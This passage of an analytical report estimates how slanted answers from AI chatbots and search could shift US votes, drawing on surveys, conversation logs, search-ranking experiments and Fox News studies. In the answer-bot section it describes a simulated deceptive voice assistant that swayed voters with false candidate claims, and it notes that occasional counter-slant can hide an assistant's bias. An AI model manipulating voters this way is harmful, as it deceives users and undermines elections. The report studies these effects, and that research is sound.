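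Unlike Pew, Change Research asked people what they expected to do rather than what they were doing. People often don't carry out such plans, and the count included those who were only "somewhat likely" to. Registered voters also tend to follow politics more than other adults do. But Pew's interviews ended 16 days before the election, so its 8% leaves out anyone who first consulted a chatbot after that.

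As the Princeton researchers describe it, the 40% figure has no time limit and covers "AI" rather than chatbots alone, so it could include earlier elections and AI summaries in search results. If it referred only to chatbots, four in five chatbot users would have asked about an election, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's results.

*Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults by the survey firm Verasight, shows how wording can produce such a high number. In the poll, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which implies that 44% do. But the question asked why people use chatbots this way, so anyone who didn't had to reject its premise. The most common reason, at 24%, was checking something they had seen online or heard from someone, which might have had little to do with an election.

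Estimates of the audience also depend on the answer options. When the Pew Research Center asked in August 2025 how often people got news from chatbots, 2% said often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The audience was therefore 9% or 25% of adults, depending on whether "rarely" counts. Six months later, Gottfried and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about whether people got news from chatbots, and 13% said yes. Many people who would choose "rarely" from a list probably say no when the only choices are yes and no.

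Pew's 8% is the best starting point for estimating how chatbots' answers about candidates affected the 2026 vote, because it measures reported behaviour during that campaign. The 15% is more useful for comparing groups of voters, or as a forecast that allows for late use. A figure like 40% is better suited to estimating how several years of political answers affected public opinion. Applying it to a single campaign would count someone whose only question was in 2024 as exposed in 2026.

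British figures are higher than Pew's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. According to AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had sought information directly relevant to their electoral choice. In Pew's American survey two years later, the corresponding figure was 15% of chatbot users. The British definition may be broader, since a question about immigration could be relevant to someone's choice without mentioning a candidate. A general election may also prompt more questions than a midterm. Applying a usage rate from one country or election to another could double or halve the estimate.

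### Who asks, and whether they vote

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on Pew's October survey, says that 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, against 4% of those aged 50 and over. Younger people are also less likely to vote, so the exposed share of voters should be lower than the exposed share of adults. If the two age groups were equally large, and 40% of the younger group and 60% of the older group voted (invented figures), the exposed share would be 7.5% of adults but 6.8% of voters. This correction is small compared with the differences between surveys. The exposed share could instead be higher among voters if, within each age group, people who ask about elections are more likely to vote than those who don't.

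In the Change Research poll, only 9% of voters undecided about the congressional election expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. The undecided were also less likely to plan on using the other sources in the poll, so the gap seems to reflect low interest in politics rather than distrust of AI. If this pattern holds, slanted answers mostly reach people who have already chosen a party, and an estimate that assumes average persuadability would be too high.

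A voter with a firm view of the parties may still know nothing about the candidates for county judge. Several voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said they relied on chatbots for lower offices, which get little news coverage. Slant might matter more in those races because voters have less other information to weigh against it. In Pew's October survey, 40% of the people using chatbots for election information, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

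Democrats and Republicans expected to ask chatbots at similar rates, so slant toward each user's own side should largely cancel out in the net shift. Expected use differed more by race than by party, with 21% of voters of colour expecting to use a chatbot, compared with 12% of white voters.

Exposure also depends on which assistant people use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. In the Washington Post's test, these four leaned left by about 34 points on average, but weighting each by its number of American users raises the average to 47. The weighted figure is rough because some people use several assistants and ChatGPT's users may not ask about politics as often as Grok's.

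### How many political questions people ask

Surveys of election use seldom record how many questions each person asked, so logs of real conversations are better evidence on frequency. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025, and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition of political content was broad enough to include asking how a government benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency, and such practical requests were far more common than statements of opinion.

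Aldahoul and Ibrahim used a narrower definition that excluded passing mentions of politics and counted 3.5% of 42,300 American conversations as political. The two results are not fully independent, because the American conversations all came from WildChat, which also supplied about three quarters of Zu's conversations.

None of these collections is a representative sample. WildChat's users used ChatGPT through a public service and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, which might have discouraged them from discussing politics. The second collection comes from a site where people compared models, and the third consists of conversations that users chose to share by public link. Zu warns against reading the results as estimates of how often all users talk about politics.

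Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If the 3.9% political share from the logs applied to these messages, the average user would send roughly one political message a week, or ten in a ten-week campaign. The true number is probably lower, because a long conversation counts as political even if only one message in it is.

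Exposure also varies widely around the average. NPR describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, while many other users presumably never mention politics. He told the chatbot that it had declined to discuss the subject on an earlier occasion. Counting political questions overstates exposure, because chatbots refuse to answer some of them.

The volume of political messages limits how many people can be heavily exposed. Of every 100 American adults, about 34 use a chatbot at least several times a week. If they averaged one political message a week, they would send 340 over ten weeks. That is about 42 each if eight people sent them all, but only eight or nine each if 40 people did. An estimate therefore can't combine exposure of 40% of adults with dozens of political answers per exposed person.

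Zu found no substantial increase in Americans' political use of AI assistants after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race, but their political conversations became more opinionated and more ideologically extreme. The comparison covers the period around the result, so it does not show whether use rose in the weeks before the vote, when it could still have affected the outcome.

### Exposure that surveys miss

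Many people receive AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. If those two habits are unrelated, about 37% of voters both look up candidates on Google and read AI summaries.

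They are exposed only if a summary appears for a political search. Google produces summaries for at least some common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers about 63 competitive races, collected from seven products that included Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. But the share of real political searches that return a summary is unclear, so 37% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. A summary may also affect each reader less than a chatbot's answer would, because it sits above the same links people would otherwise have read.

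Ordinary questions are another source of exposure. Someone who asks why a local factory closed may get an answer that stresses foreign competition, automation or corporate greed, and each explanation favours a different political view. GPT-4o, for example, framed the Seattle strike in liberal terms. Questions like these are common. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about.

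The log studies can't show how much political framing these people receive. Zu's classifiers read only the users' messages, so they would miss a political answer to a question that wasn't political. Aldahoul and Ibrahim's classifier was told to ignore incidental mentions. Up to half of adults may be exposed in this way, but the answers they see probably carry less slant on any issue that decides votes. This exposure needs a separate calculation with its own effect per answer, because adding these people to the 8% who ask about elections would assume that a remark about a factory has the same effect as advice on a Senate race.

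### Errors in what people report

Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure with surveys, because a few mistaken answers from the majority can make up much of the total. Suppose that 6% of adults ask chatbots about an election, and all of them say so. If 2% of everyone else says yes by mistake, the survey result will be nearly 8%, and almost a quarter of the people counted as users will never have asked. Pew's margin of error of 1.5 points covers random sampling error but not such mistakes.

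The people who answer surveys may also be unusual. Pew recruits its panel at random, but after refusals and dropouts the cumulative response rate in October was 3%. Weighting corrects for age and other known characteristics, but may not fully correct for an interest in politics. Change Research found its respondents through online advertisements and text messages, and all of them answered online, which could over-represent people comfortable with new technology. Dishonest responses are also a growing problem. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* cites fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys as reasons the midterms were so hard to poll.

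These errors mostly inflate the figures for chatbots. For search summaries, the larger risk is undercounting, because people may read one and remember only that they searched Google.

### Low, middle and high assumptions

The table below gives the share of American voters exposed in a ten-week campaign and the number of political answers each receives. It leaves out ordinary questions with incidental framing. The middle share matches the Change Research poll and is close to the British figure. It is also at the top of the 10% to 15% range that Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* takes from recent surveys. The figure of five answers per person is based on a judgement that a little over a fifth of political messages concern something that could affect a vote. The high case counts every political message as relevant.

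| Assumption | Voters exposed | Answers per exposed voter | Source of the share | Source of the number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 1 | Pew (Van Green) | The minimum that counts as exposure |
| Middle | 15% | 5 | Change Research (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*) | Judgement between the low and high cases |
| High | 40% | 9 | NCoC and Carter Center (cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project) | Calculated from Zu and Gottfried and colleagues |

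## What the search-ranking experiments show

A national estimate also needs the effect of one exposure on the person who receives it. Some of the largest numbers cited in public debate come from search-engine experiments that long predate ChatGPT. Robert Epstein, a psychologist, and Ronald Robertson coined the term "search engine manipulation effect" for the change in people's preferences when a search engine ranks pages that favour one side above pages that favour the other. Their 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Epstein reprinted it as an appendix to *America's Digital Shield*, his 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

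### The same pages in different orders

For each of their first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 people around San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. They wanted participants with no existing preference, and the participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10. Participants read short biographies and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen, and said again whom they would vote for. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages at the top and the most pro-Abbott pages at the bottom, a second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

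All participants could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. They clicked most on the top results and spent most of their time on the first screen, as users of real search engines do, so in practice the order determined which side's case they read.

In the second and third experiments, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate into fourth or third place. The share of people in the biased groups who showed signs of noticing the bias fell from 25% without the disguise to 15% and then to zero. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people.

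The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 people from all 50 American states. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 English-speaking voters who had not yet cast their ballots. Each voter saw search results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group. They already knew the candidates well, rating their familiarity with each at about 8 out of 10.

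### Vote manipulation power

Epstein and Robertson summarise each experiment with a measure they call vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the candidate their list favoured:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people, in all the biased groups together, who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the first experiment, Gillard's support in the group with the pro-Gillard list rose from 8 to 22. Abbott's support in the group with the pro-Abbott list rose from 23 to 24. The starting total is 8 + 23 = 31, so

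VMP = (22 − 8 + 24 − 23) / 31 = 15/31 = 48%

Fourteen of those 15 extra votes came from one group of 34 people, in which Gillard had started with only 8 supporters, compared with 17 in the control group. Part of her gain may have been a return toward the average after a low start that was due to chance. The fourth experiment is much better evidence because it had 700 people in each group and the groups started with almost the same preferences.

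The last column below divides the same extra votes by everyone who saw a biased list.

| Experiment | Participants | Candidates | VMP | Net gain for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 in San Diego | Australian | 48.4% | 22 points |
| 2 | 102 in San Diego | Australian | 63.3% | 28 points |
| 3 | 102 in San Diego | Australian | 36.7% | 16 points |
| 4 | 2,100 across the US | Australian | 37.1% | 19 points |
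| 5 | 2,150 across India | Indian | 10.6% | 4 points |

To get from an experiment to an election with two candidates, Epstein and Robertson use a second formula:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In the paper's example, 80% of voters have access, 10% of those are undecided, and biased rankings raise the favoured candidate's support among the undecided by 25%. W is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%. Out of 1,000 voters, 80 are online and undecided. Biased rankings change their split from 40–40 to 50–30, which gives the favoured candidate a 20-vote lead. Only ten people have changed their minds, so the candidate's share of the total vote rises by one percentage point.

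### Zweig's criticism

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, argues that these results greatly exaggerate the effect. Her main objection is that VMP adds together shifts towards opposing candidates. A search engine could swing the Australian election only by favouring either Gillard or Abbott, yet VMP combines Gillard's gains in one group with Abbott's gains in another. When Epstein and Robertson introduce their election formula, they describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. In the first experiment, however, VMP was 48%, while the net gain was 15 of the 68 people who saw a biased list, or 22%.

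Zweig also shows that VMP can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a proportion of voters. In her example, there are three groups of 600 people, and each group starts with 200 supporters for each of three candidates. In every group, support for the candidate favoured by the list rises to 420. VMP is then 3 × 220 / 600, or 110%, although the net shift towards the favoured candidate is about 37% of each group.

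Zweig is right about the description, but the formula is valid in a two-candidate race. VMP divides the two groups' total gains by their total starting support, so it is an average percentage increase weighted by starting support and can exceed 100% without error. It also equals the lead created among undecided voters who would otherwise have split evenly, because each person who switches changes the lead by two votes. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) interpret the measure this way in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a later paper on single answers. They calculate that with a VMP of 39%, 19.5 of every 100 undecided voters change sides and the favoured candidate leads by 39 points. They don't present this as a reply to Zweig, but it answers her objection to the formula and confirms that only about half as many people switch as the original description implied.

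Her third objection is that the measure ignores the control group. In the fourth experiment, Gillard gained 6 points among people who saw the balanced list, perhaps because the pages as a whole made her look better. Some of her 25-point gain in the pro-Gillard group was therefore not due to the ranking, and subtracting the control group's change leaves 18 points. The same shift toward Gillard hid part of the pro-Abbott list's effect, which rises from 13 points to 19 after the correction. The two corrections nearly cancel, so ignoring the control group misstated each candidate's gain in this experiment but did not inflate the average, which stays at about 19 points.

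For India, Zweig uses the raw vote counts. Gandhi gained 29 votes in his group of 709, Kejriwal 16 in his group of 688 and Modi 32 in his group of 753, or between 2% and 4% of all voters in each group. As a share of those who had first preferred someone else, the gains were between 3% and 10%. This second measure is close to a persuasion rate, but it compares people with their own earlier answers rather than with an untreated group.

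The Indian experiment had no control group, so the effect of a balanced list on voters is unknown, but the three groups can be compared with one another. Each candidate's support changed by 5 to 7 points more in the group whose list favoured him than in the other two. This gap should be larger than the effect of replacing a balanced list with a slanted one, because the other groups saw lists that favoured his rivals. Zweig's range of 2% to 4% is therefore a reasonable summary of the only experiment with a real election, and she notes that a shift of that size could still decide a close American race.

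### Where the 20% and 80% came from

According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". VMP exceeded 20% in all the American experiments but not in the Indian one. Zweig traces the 20% figure to a recalculation of the Indian data. In that experiment, 133 people switched to the candidate their list favoured and 56 switched away. Dropping those 56 from the sample raises VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%.

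Epstein and Robertson justify the exclusion by arguing that a search company with detailed profiles of its users could avoid showing biased rankings to people likely to react against them. But the researchers identified these people by how they had already reacted, which no company could do in advance. The recalculated figure therefore counts only movement in the direction of the bias, rather than net movement.

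The 80% figure is the VMP among moderate Republicans in the United States in the fourth experiment. Zweig mistakenly places it in India, but her objection still applies. When researchers divide a sample by party, age, income, religion and marital status, some small group will show an extreme result by chance. Epstein and Robertson's confidence interval for moderate Republicans, 62.5% to 97.5%, implies that the favoured candidates' supporters in that group rose from about 20 to about 36. In India, dividing the sample in the same way turned up a group, conservative women, whose support for the favoured candidate fell by 12%.

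Epstein has used this research to make claims about real elections. He told the Senate that Google shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) describes how he made a similar estimate for three California congressional districts in 2018. He tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters, judged which way the results leaned, and used a model of the ranking effect to project that the results had won the Democrats 35,455 votes.

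A projection like this estimates a change in votes without measuring one. It depends on how many undecided voters use Google to choose a candidate, which Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies, questioned in the same article. It also depends on what counts as the political centre. Mainstream newspapers dominated Google's results, and Epstein argued that Breitbart, a hard-right site, deserved more prominence because of its large readership. Google's chief executive told Congress that the company had investigated Epstein's findings and considered his method flawed. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dr. Robert Epstein*, Epstein (2023) defended his work in general terms, pointing to its publication in peer-reviewed journals.

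### Replications and warnings

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues from Northeastern University repeated the fourth experiment using the 2015 British contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They found a VMP of 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the original. Most participants were again Americans recruited online, so the result shows that the effect appears reliably in this setting, but not whether British voters would react as strongly.

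The same study randomly assigned 3,600 people to three versions of the search engine to test whether warnings help. A banner saying the results were biased towards a named candidate reduced VMP to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result naming the candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%, and people then clicked more on lower-ranked pages. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the effect. People may therefore discount a source less than they should, even when they know which way it leans.

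Among participants who were given no warning, the 8% who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, with a VMP of 67.9% against 36.8%. Epstein attributes this to people trusting search rankings so much that they take a lopsided list as evidence of which candidate is better. However, participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have read the pages more closely and so absorbed more of the one-sided material.

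The effect extends beyond candidates. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. These are relative increases. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, support rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people, or about 13 percentage points. Epstein and Li excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs on the topic.

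*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), which came from outside Epstein's group, reports a more conditional result. Participants stated an opinion and then saw up to ten search results, arranged to be either as biased or as balanced as possible. The bias of the list helped to predict how far opinions moved only in trials where the participant opened at least one article. This suggests that reading the articles, rather than seeing the ranked list, persuades people. But people who click may differ from people who don't, so limiting the analysis to trials with clicks loses some of the protection of random assignment.

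### One answer instead of a list

The three experiments in *The Answer Bot Effect*, with 1,736 American participants, come closest to testing AI assistants. Epstein and his colleagues use "answer bot" for any device that gives a single answer instead of a list, such as a voice assistant or the answer box above Google's results.

In the first experiment, an answer box added little to the effect of search results that were already biased the same way. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, though people with the box opened about a fifth fewer results. In the second, the search results were balanced and only the box was biased. It opened by stating that one candidate, again Gillard or Abbott, was better. VMP was 38.6%, although the box barely changed how much people liked or trusted the candidates. Participants had little information and may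 have simply followed the recommendation.

The third experiment used a simulated voice assistant and the candidates in Australia's 2019 election, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. American participants picked questions from a list of ten and heard the answers. For one question, one group heard that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group heard the same answer with the names swapped. One answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, four answers 59.5% and six answers 65.8%, so most of the shift came from the first answer.

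These answers went beyond slant, because swapping the names meant that at least one group heard false claims about the candidates' policies. Independent raters scored the answers' bias at about 3.3 out of 5. The experiment measures how a deceptive assistant could affect people who know almost nothing else about the candidates, not the effect of ordinary default slant.

People who noticed bias in direct answers were generally swayed less by it, unlike those who noticed it in search rankings. In the second experiment, VMP was 12.5% among people who reported bias in the answer box and 44.4% among those who didn't. Among people who heard four spoken answers with the same lean, the figures were 21.7% and 75.0%. With six answers, the difference nearly vanished. Epstein and his colleagues conclude that people who detect bias in a direct answer trust it less, whereas the habit of finding correct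 facts at the top of a search page keeps them from suspecting a biased list.

When one of the six answers favoured the other candidate, 7% of people reported bias, compared with 41% when all six leaned the same way. VMP was still 50.0%. If an assistant usually leans one way but sometimes favours the other side, its slant could therefore be harder to notice and still have an effect.

### What carries over to assistants

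The ranking experiments show that changing only the order of real pages can change people's choices. An assistant similarly decides which arguments to put first and which to leave out. A slanted answer could have more influence than a slanted list, because readers can scroll down the list to the other side's pages but may not know what the answer left out.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what voters already know. In the fourth experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people unfamiliar with the candidates and 19.3% among those who reported knowing them well. The Indian result was even lower, and it is the better guide to a presidential race. The American experiments are more relevant to a voter asking an assistant about candidates for county judge, whose names may be as unfamiliar as Gillard's was to people in San Diego.

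Even the Indian figure can't be used as an estimate of the effect of a typical political answer from ChatGPT or Claude. The lists put the strongest material for one candidate first and the strongest material for the rival last. In the British replication, their overall bias was about 2.8 on a scale from -5 to 5. In the Princeton study before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT's memory moved its answers about 0.08 points towards the user's party on a scale running to 3. The gap is too wide to ignore, even though the two scales measure different things and an effect need not shrink in proportion to the slant.

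The setting also encouraged people to change their minds. Researchers told them to study the candidates and choose one, then asked them again within minutes. At home, the same person might skim an answer and hear the opposite view from a friend the next day. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect could be temporary. They speculate that repeated exposure would strengthen it, which *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* later tested.

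None of these experiments tested user-aligned slant, because the participant's politics did not affect which candidate or view a list or answer favoured.

Finally, the election formula treats internet access as exposure, which makes i 80% in Epstein and Robertson's example. For assistants, i should be the share of undecided voters who ask about the election. In the Change Research poll, only 9% of voters undecided about the congressional race expected to use a chatbot. Using 9% for i and keeping the example's other numbers reduces the largest margin that biased answers could overturn from 2 points to about 0.2. Replacing the assumed VMP of 25% with India's 10.6% reduces it further to about 0.1 points, or 0.05 points of vote share. This estimate still assumes answers as one-sided as the lists in the experiment.

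## What slanted news has done to votes

Participants in the ranking experiments stated their voting intentions a few minutes after a search. Economists who study slanted news instead use official election results, which record how millions of people voted after months or years of watching and reading. Because these economists can't control who watches or reads what, they rely on natural experiments.

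### Towns with and without Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996, with coverage well to the right of the other American networks'. Most households could watch it only if their local cable company carried it. Cable systems could carry only a limited number of channels, and companies signed with Fox at different times. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, offered Fox in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

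DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns in 28 states, about a fifth of which had Fox by 2000. They measured the change in each town's Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000, adjusting for census characteristics and the size of the cable system. Republicans gained 0.42 points more in Fox towns than in other towns in the same congressional district, and 0.69 points more than in other towns in the same county. About 35% of households could get the channel, so they put the national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 points, or roughly 200,000 votes.

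Fox does not appear to have gone first to towns that were already turning Republican. Having Fox in 2000 did not predict how a town's vote changed from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, before the channel existed. Towns that got Fox between 2000 and 2003 showed no extra Republican gain by 2000 either. However, an earlier draft of the same study found no effect, which suggests that the estimate is sensitive to the data and methods.

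Fox News also helped Republicans it hardly mentioned. In the two months before the 2000 election, two of its main shows mentioned the candidates in New York's Senate race 99 times and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. Republican Senate candidates gained about 0.7 points in Fox towns outside New York, and the effect in New York was not significantly larger. Fox seems to have shifted viewers' general party preferences, not just their views of particular candidates. An assistant's slant on issues could also affect candidates it never discusses.

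Some of the gain may have come from new voters instead of converts. Total votes rose 1.8% more in Fox towns than in other towns in the same county. Compared with other towns in the same district, they rose only 0.5% more, which could be chance.

### Why the persuasion rate runs from 3% to 28%

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican to do so. Most of this range comes from disagreement about who counts as a viewer.

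The persuasion rate divides the gain in votes by the gain in audience, with an adjustment for people who already agreed. A market research firm had measured Fox's audience in two ways. It asked people whether they had watched Fox in the past seven days, and it had them keep a diary, counting as viewers those who watched for at least a full half hour. In the towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan could match to election data, 16.6% of people counted as viewers by the seven-day question but only 3.5% by the diary.

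| Comparison | Extra Republican gain | Extra viewers (recall) | Persuasion rate (recall) | Extra viewers (diary) | Persuasion rate (diary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within districts | 0.42 points | 12.7 points | 3.4% | 3.7 points | 11.6% |
| Within counties | 0.69 points | 8.6 points | 8.3% | 2.5 points | 28.3% |

Each row attributes the same votes either to a large group of mostly casual viewers or to a small group of regular ones. The choice between districts and counties widens the range further, because the comparison within counties gives a larger gain in votes and a smaller gain in audience. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The 28.3% has a standard error of about 10 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 48%.

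The 28% rate describes people who watched a partisan channel for at least half an hour in a week, so applying it to everyone who has ever asked an assistant a political question would greatly overstate the effect.

### The comparison towns that had Fox after all

DellaVigna and Kaplan noticed that 2.6% of people in towns recorded as not having Fox on cable watched it for half an hour a week. They suggested that these people had satellite dishes or that the cable records were wrong. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, checked the records against data from the ratings company Nielsen and found that nearly 40% of these comparison towns did have Fox on cable in 2000, and a quarter had had it since 1998.

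With the better data, the estimated effect falls from between 0.4 and 0.7 points to between 0.26 and 0.36. The fall is surprising because putting Fox towns in the comparison group would normally make the channel's effect look smaller, so correcting the mistake should have raised the estimate. The errors may have been more common in towns with particular voting trends, or the fall may be partly chance. The persuasion rates can't be scaled down to match, because the same errors affected the estimates of how many extra viewers Fox gained.

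### Channel position as an accident

By 2002 the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox, so few towns without it were left to compare in later elections. Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's number instead. Fox might be channel 25 on one cable system and channel 65 on another. The most popular channels tend to have low numbers, and viewers changing channels are more likely to stop at a nearby one than a distant one. In the American Economic Association's *The partisan news effect on politics* (2017), Yurukoglu traces the idea to a merger dispute in which Bloomberg feared that the cable company Comcast would move Bloomberg's business channel to a number where nobody would find it.

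Economists call a chance influence of this kind an instrument. It has to change how much people watch, be unrelated to their politics and affect their votes only through what they watch. Fox's channel number depended largely on when a cable system signed with Fox and upgraded its equipment, because new channels often took the next free number. Channel numbers then changed little from year to year.

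Each place further down the channel list reduced Fox viewing by about 0.17 minutes a week, averaged over all households, including those that never watched. It also reduced the Republican John McCain's share of the 2008 vote by 0.027 points. If position affects votes only through viewing, dividing the change in votes by the change in viewing implies that one extra minute a week raised McCain's share by about 0.15 points. Also adjusting for local satellite subscribers' viewing lowers the estimate to 0.12 points. One standard deviation in position changed viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week, which at that rate changes the vote by 0.3 points.

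The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0.01 to 0.6 points, so it barely excludes zero. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared areas within the same county, their estimates were similar in size, but the intervals included zero.

The main threat to the method is that cable companies might have given Fox better (lower) channel positions where people already wanted to watch it. Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign of this. Fox's position was no lower in areas where residents' age, income and other characteristics predicted Republican voting or Fox viewing, or in areas that had voted more Republican or donated more to Republicans in 1996.

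Comparing cable and satellite subscribers was a stronger test, because it could also pick up local tastes that census variables miss. Satellite subscribers live in the same areas as cable subscribers but see one national channel list. Fox's position on cable predicted viewing only among cable subscribers. If cable companies had put Fox near the top in places that liked it, its cable position would also have predicted how much satellite subscribers watched it.

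The 0.3-point estimate applies to people whose viewing depends on a channel's number. Moving Fox from channel 65 to channel 25 doesn't change whether devoted fans or firm opponents watch it. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that the people in between have weaker political attachments and are easier to persuade. If so, the average viewer would respond less.

The same method found no clear effect for MSNBC, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. The channel had far fewer viewers than Fox, and until about 2006 its language closely resembled CNN's. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether left-leaning television persuades people.

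### A model of choosing news and changing with it

The effect of 2.5 minutes doesn't show how an election would have gone without Fox. For that, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which every voter and every channel has a position on a line from left to right. Viewers are more likely to watch a channel close to their own position, and watching then moves them closer to it. Leaving out random changes, and supposing that a voter watches only one channel, her position after a year is

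r′ = (r + ρTc) / (1 + ρT)

Here r is her position at the start of the year, c is the channel's position, T is the number of hours she watches each week, and ρ is the strength of the channel's influence. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate ρ at about 0.052. A voter at 0 who watches an hour a week of a channel at 2 therefore moves to about 0.1, or 5% of the way to the channel's position. She is now slightly more likely to watch the same channel next year, which would move her further. She votes Republican if her position is to the right of a cut-off that differs between elections.

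They chose values for ρ and the other parameters so that simulated voters reproduced the patterns in the real data, including the effect of channel position on viewing and votes. They then removed Fox from the simulated cable systems and recalculated the results. The table separates estimates based only on differences between real places from those that also depend on the model.

| Result | Effect on the Republican vote share | Basis |
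|---|---|---|
| Fox available in a town, 2000 (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | +0.4 to +0.7 points | Measured |
| The same, with corrected data (Martin and Yurukoglu) | +0.26 to +0.36 points | Measured |
| 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, 2008 | +0.3 points | Measured, for people moved by channel position |
| Removing Fox from cable, 2000 | −0.46 points | Model |
| Removing Fox from cable, 2004 | −3.59 points | Model |
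| Removing Fox from cable, 2008 | −6.34 points | Model |

The modelled effect grows so much because Fox roughly doubled its audience between 2000 and 2008, its language moved to the right, and its influence on each viewer accumulated from year to year.

The 2008 figure is mainly the effect of 2.5 minutes of viewing scaled up about 24 times. The average household in the model watched about an hour of Fox a week, which at 0.12 points a minute comes to 7.2 points, close to the model's 6.34. This scaling assumes that habitual viewers respond much like people who came across the channel by accident. It also increases the uncertainty, so for a full hour the interval around the measured effect would run from 0.3 points to about 15.

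There are other reasons to doubt the later figures. McCain won about 46% of the two-party vote in 2008, so the model implies that he would have won about 40% without Fox. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were "larger than we expected". The model also gives Fox a persuasion rate of 58% in 2000, twice the highest estimate in DellaVigna and Kaplan's range. It assumes, too, that no viewer reacts to a channel by moving the other way.

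Martin and Yurukoglu's model gives a nationwide effect of 0.46 points for 2000, which they consider in line with the corrected estimate of 0.26 to 0.36. The corrected estimate applies only to towns that had the channel and would be smaller if averaged over the country, so the model exceeds the measured effect by more than the difference between these figures. No other election allows this comparison. The measured results support an effect of a few tenths of a point from a new partisan channel, while the claim that Fox's effect had reached several points by 2008 depends on the model.

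### Changing two words

Fox differed from its rivals in its hosts, guests and choice of stories. A slight lean in an assistant's answers is more like a change of vocabulary. In April 2013, the Associated Press (AP) made such a change when it abruptly banned "illegal immigrant", the term it had recommended for people living in the country without authorisation. The AP is a news agency, and many American newspapers and broadcasters reprint its articles with little or no editing.

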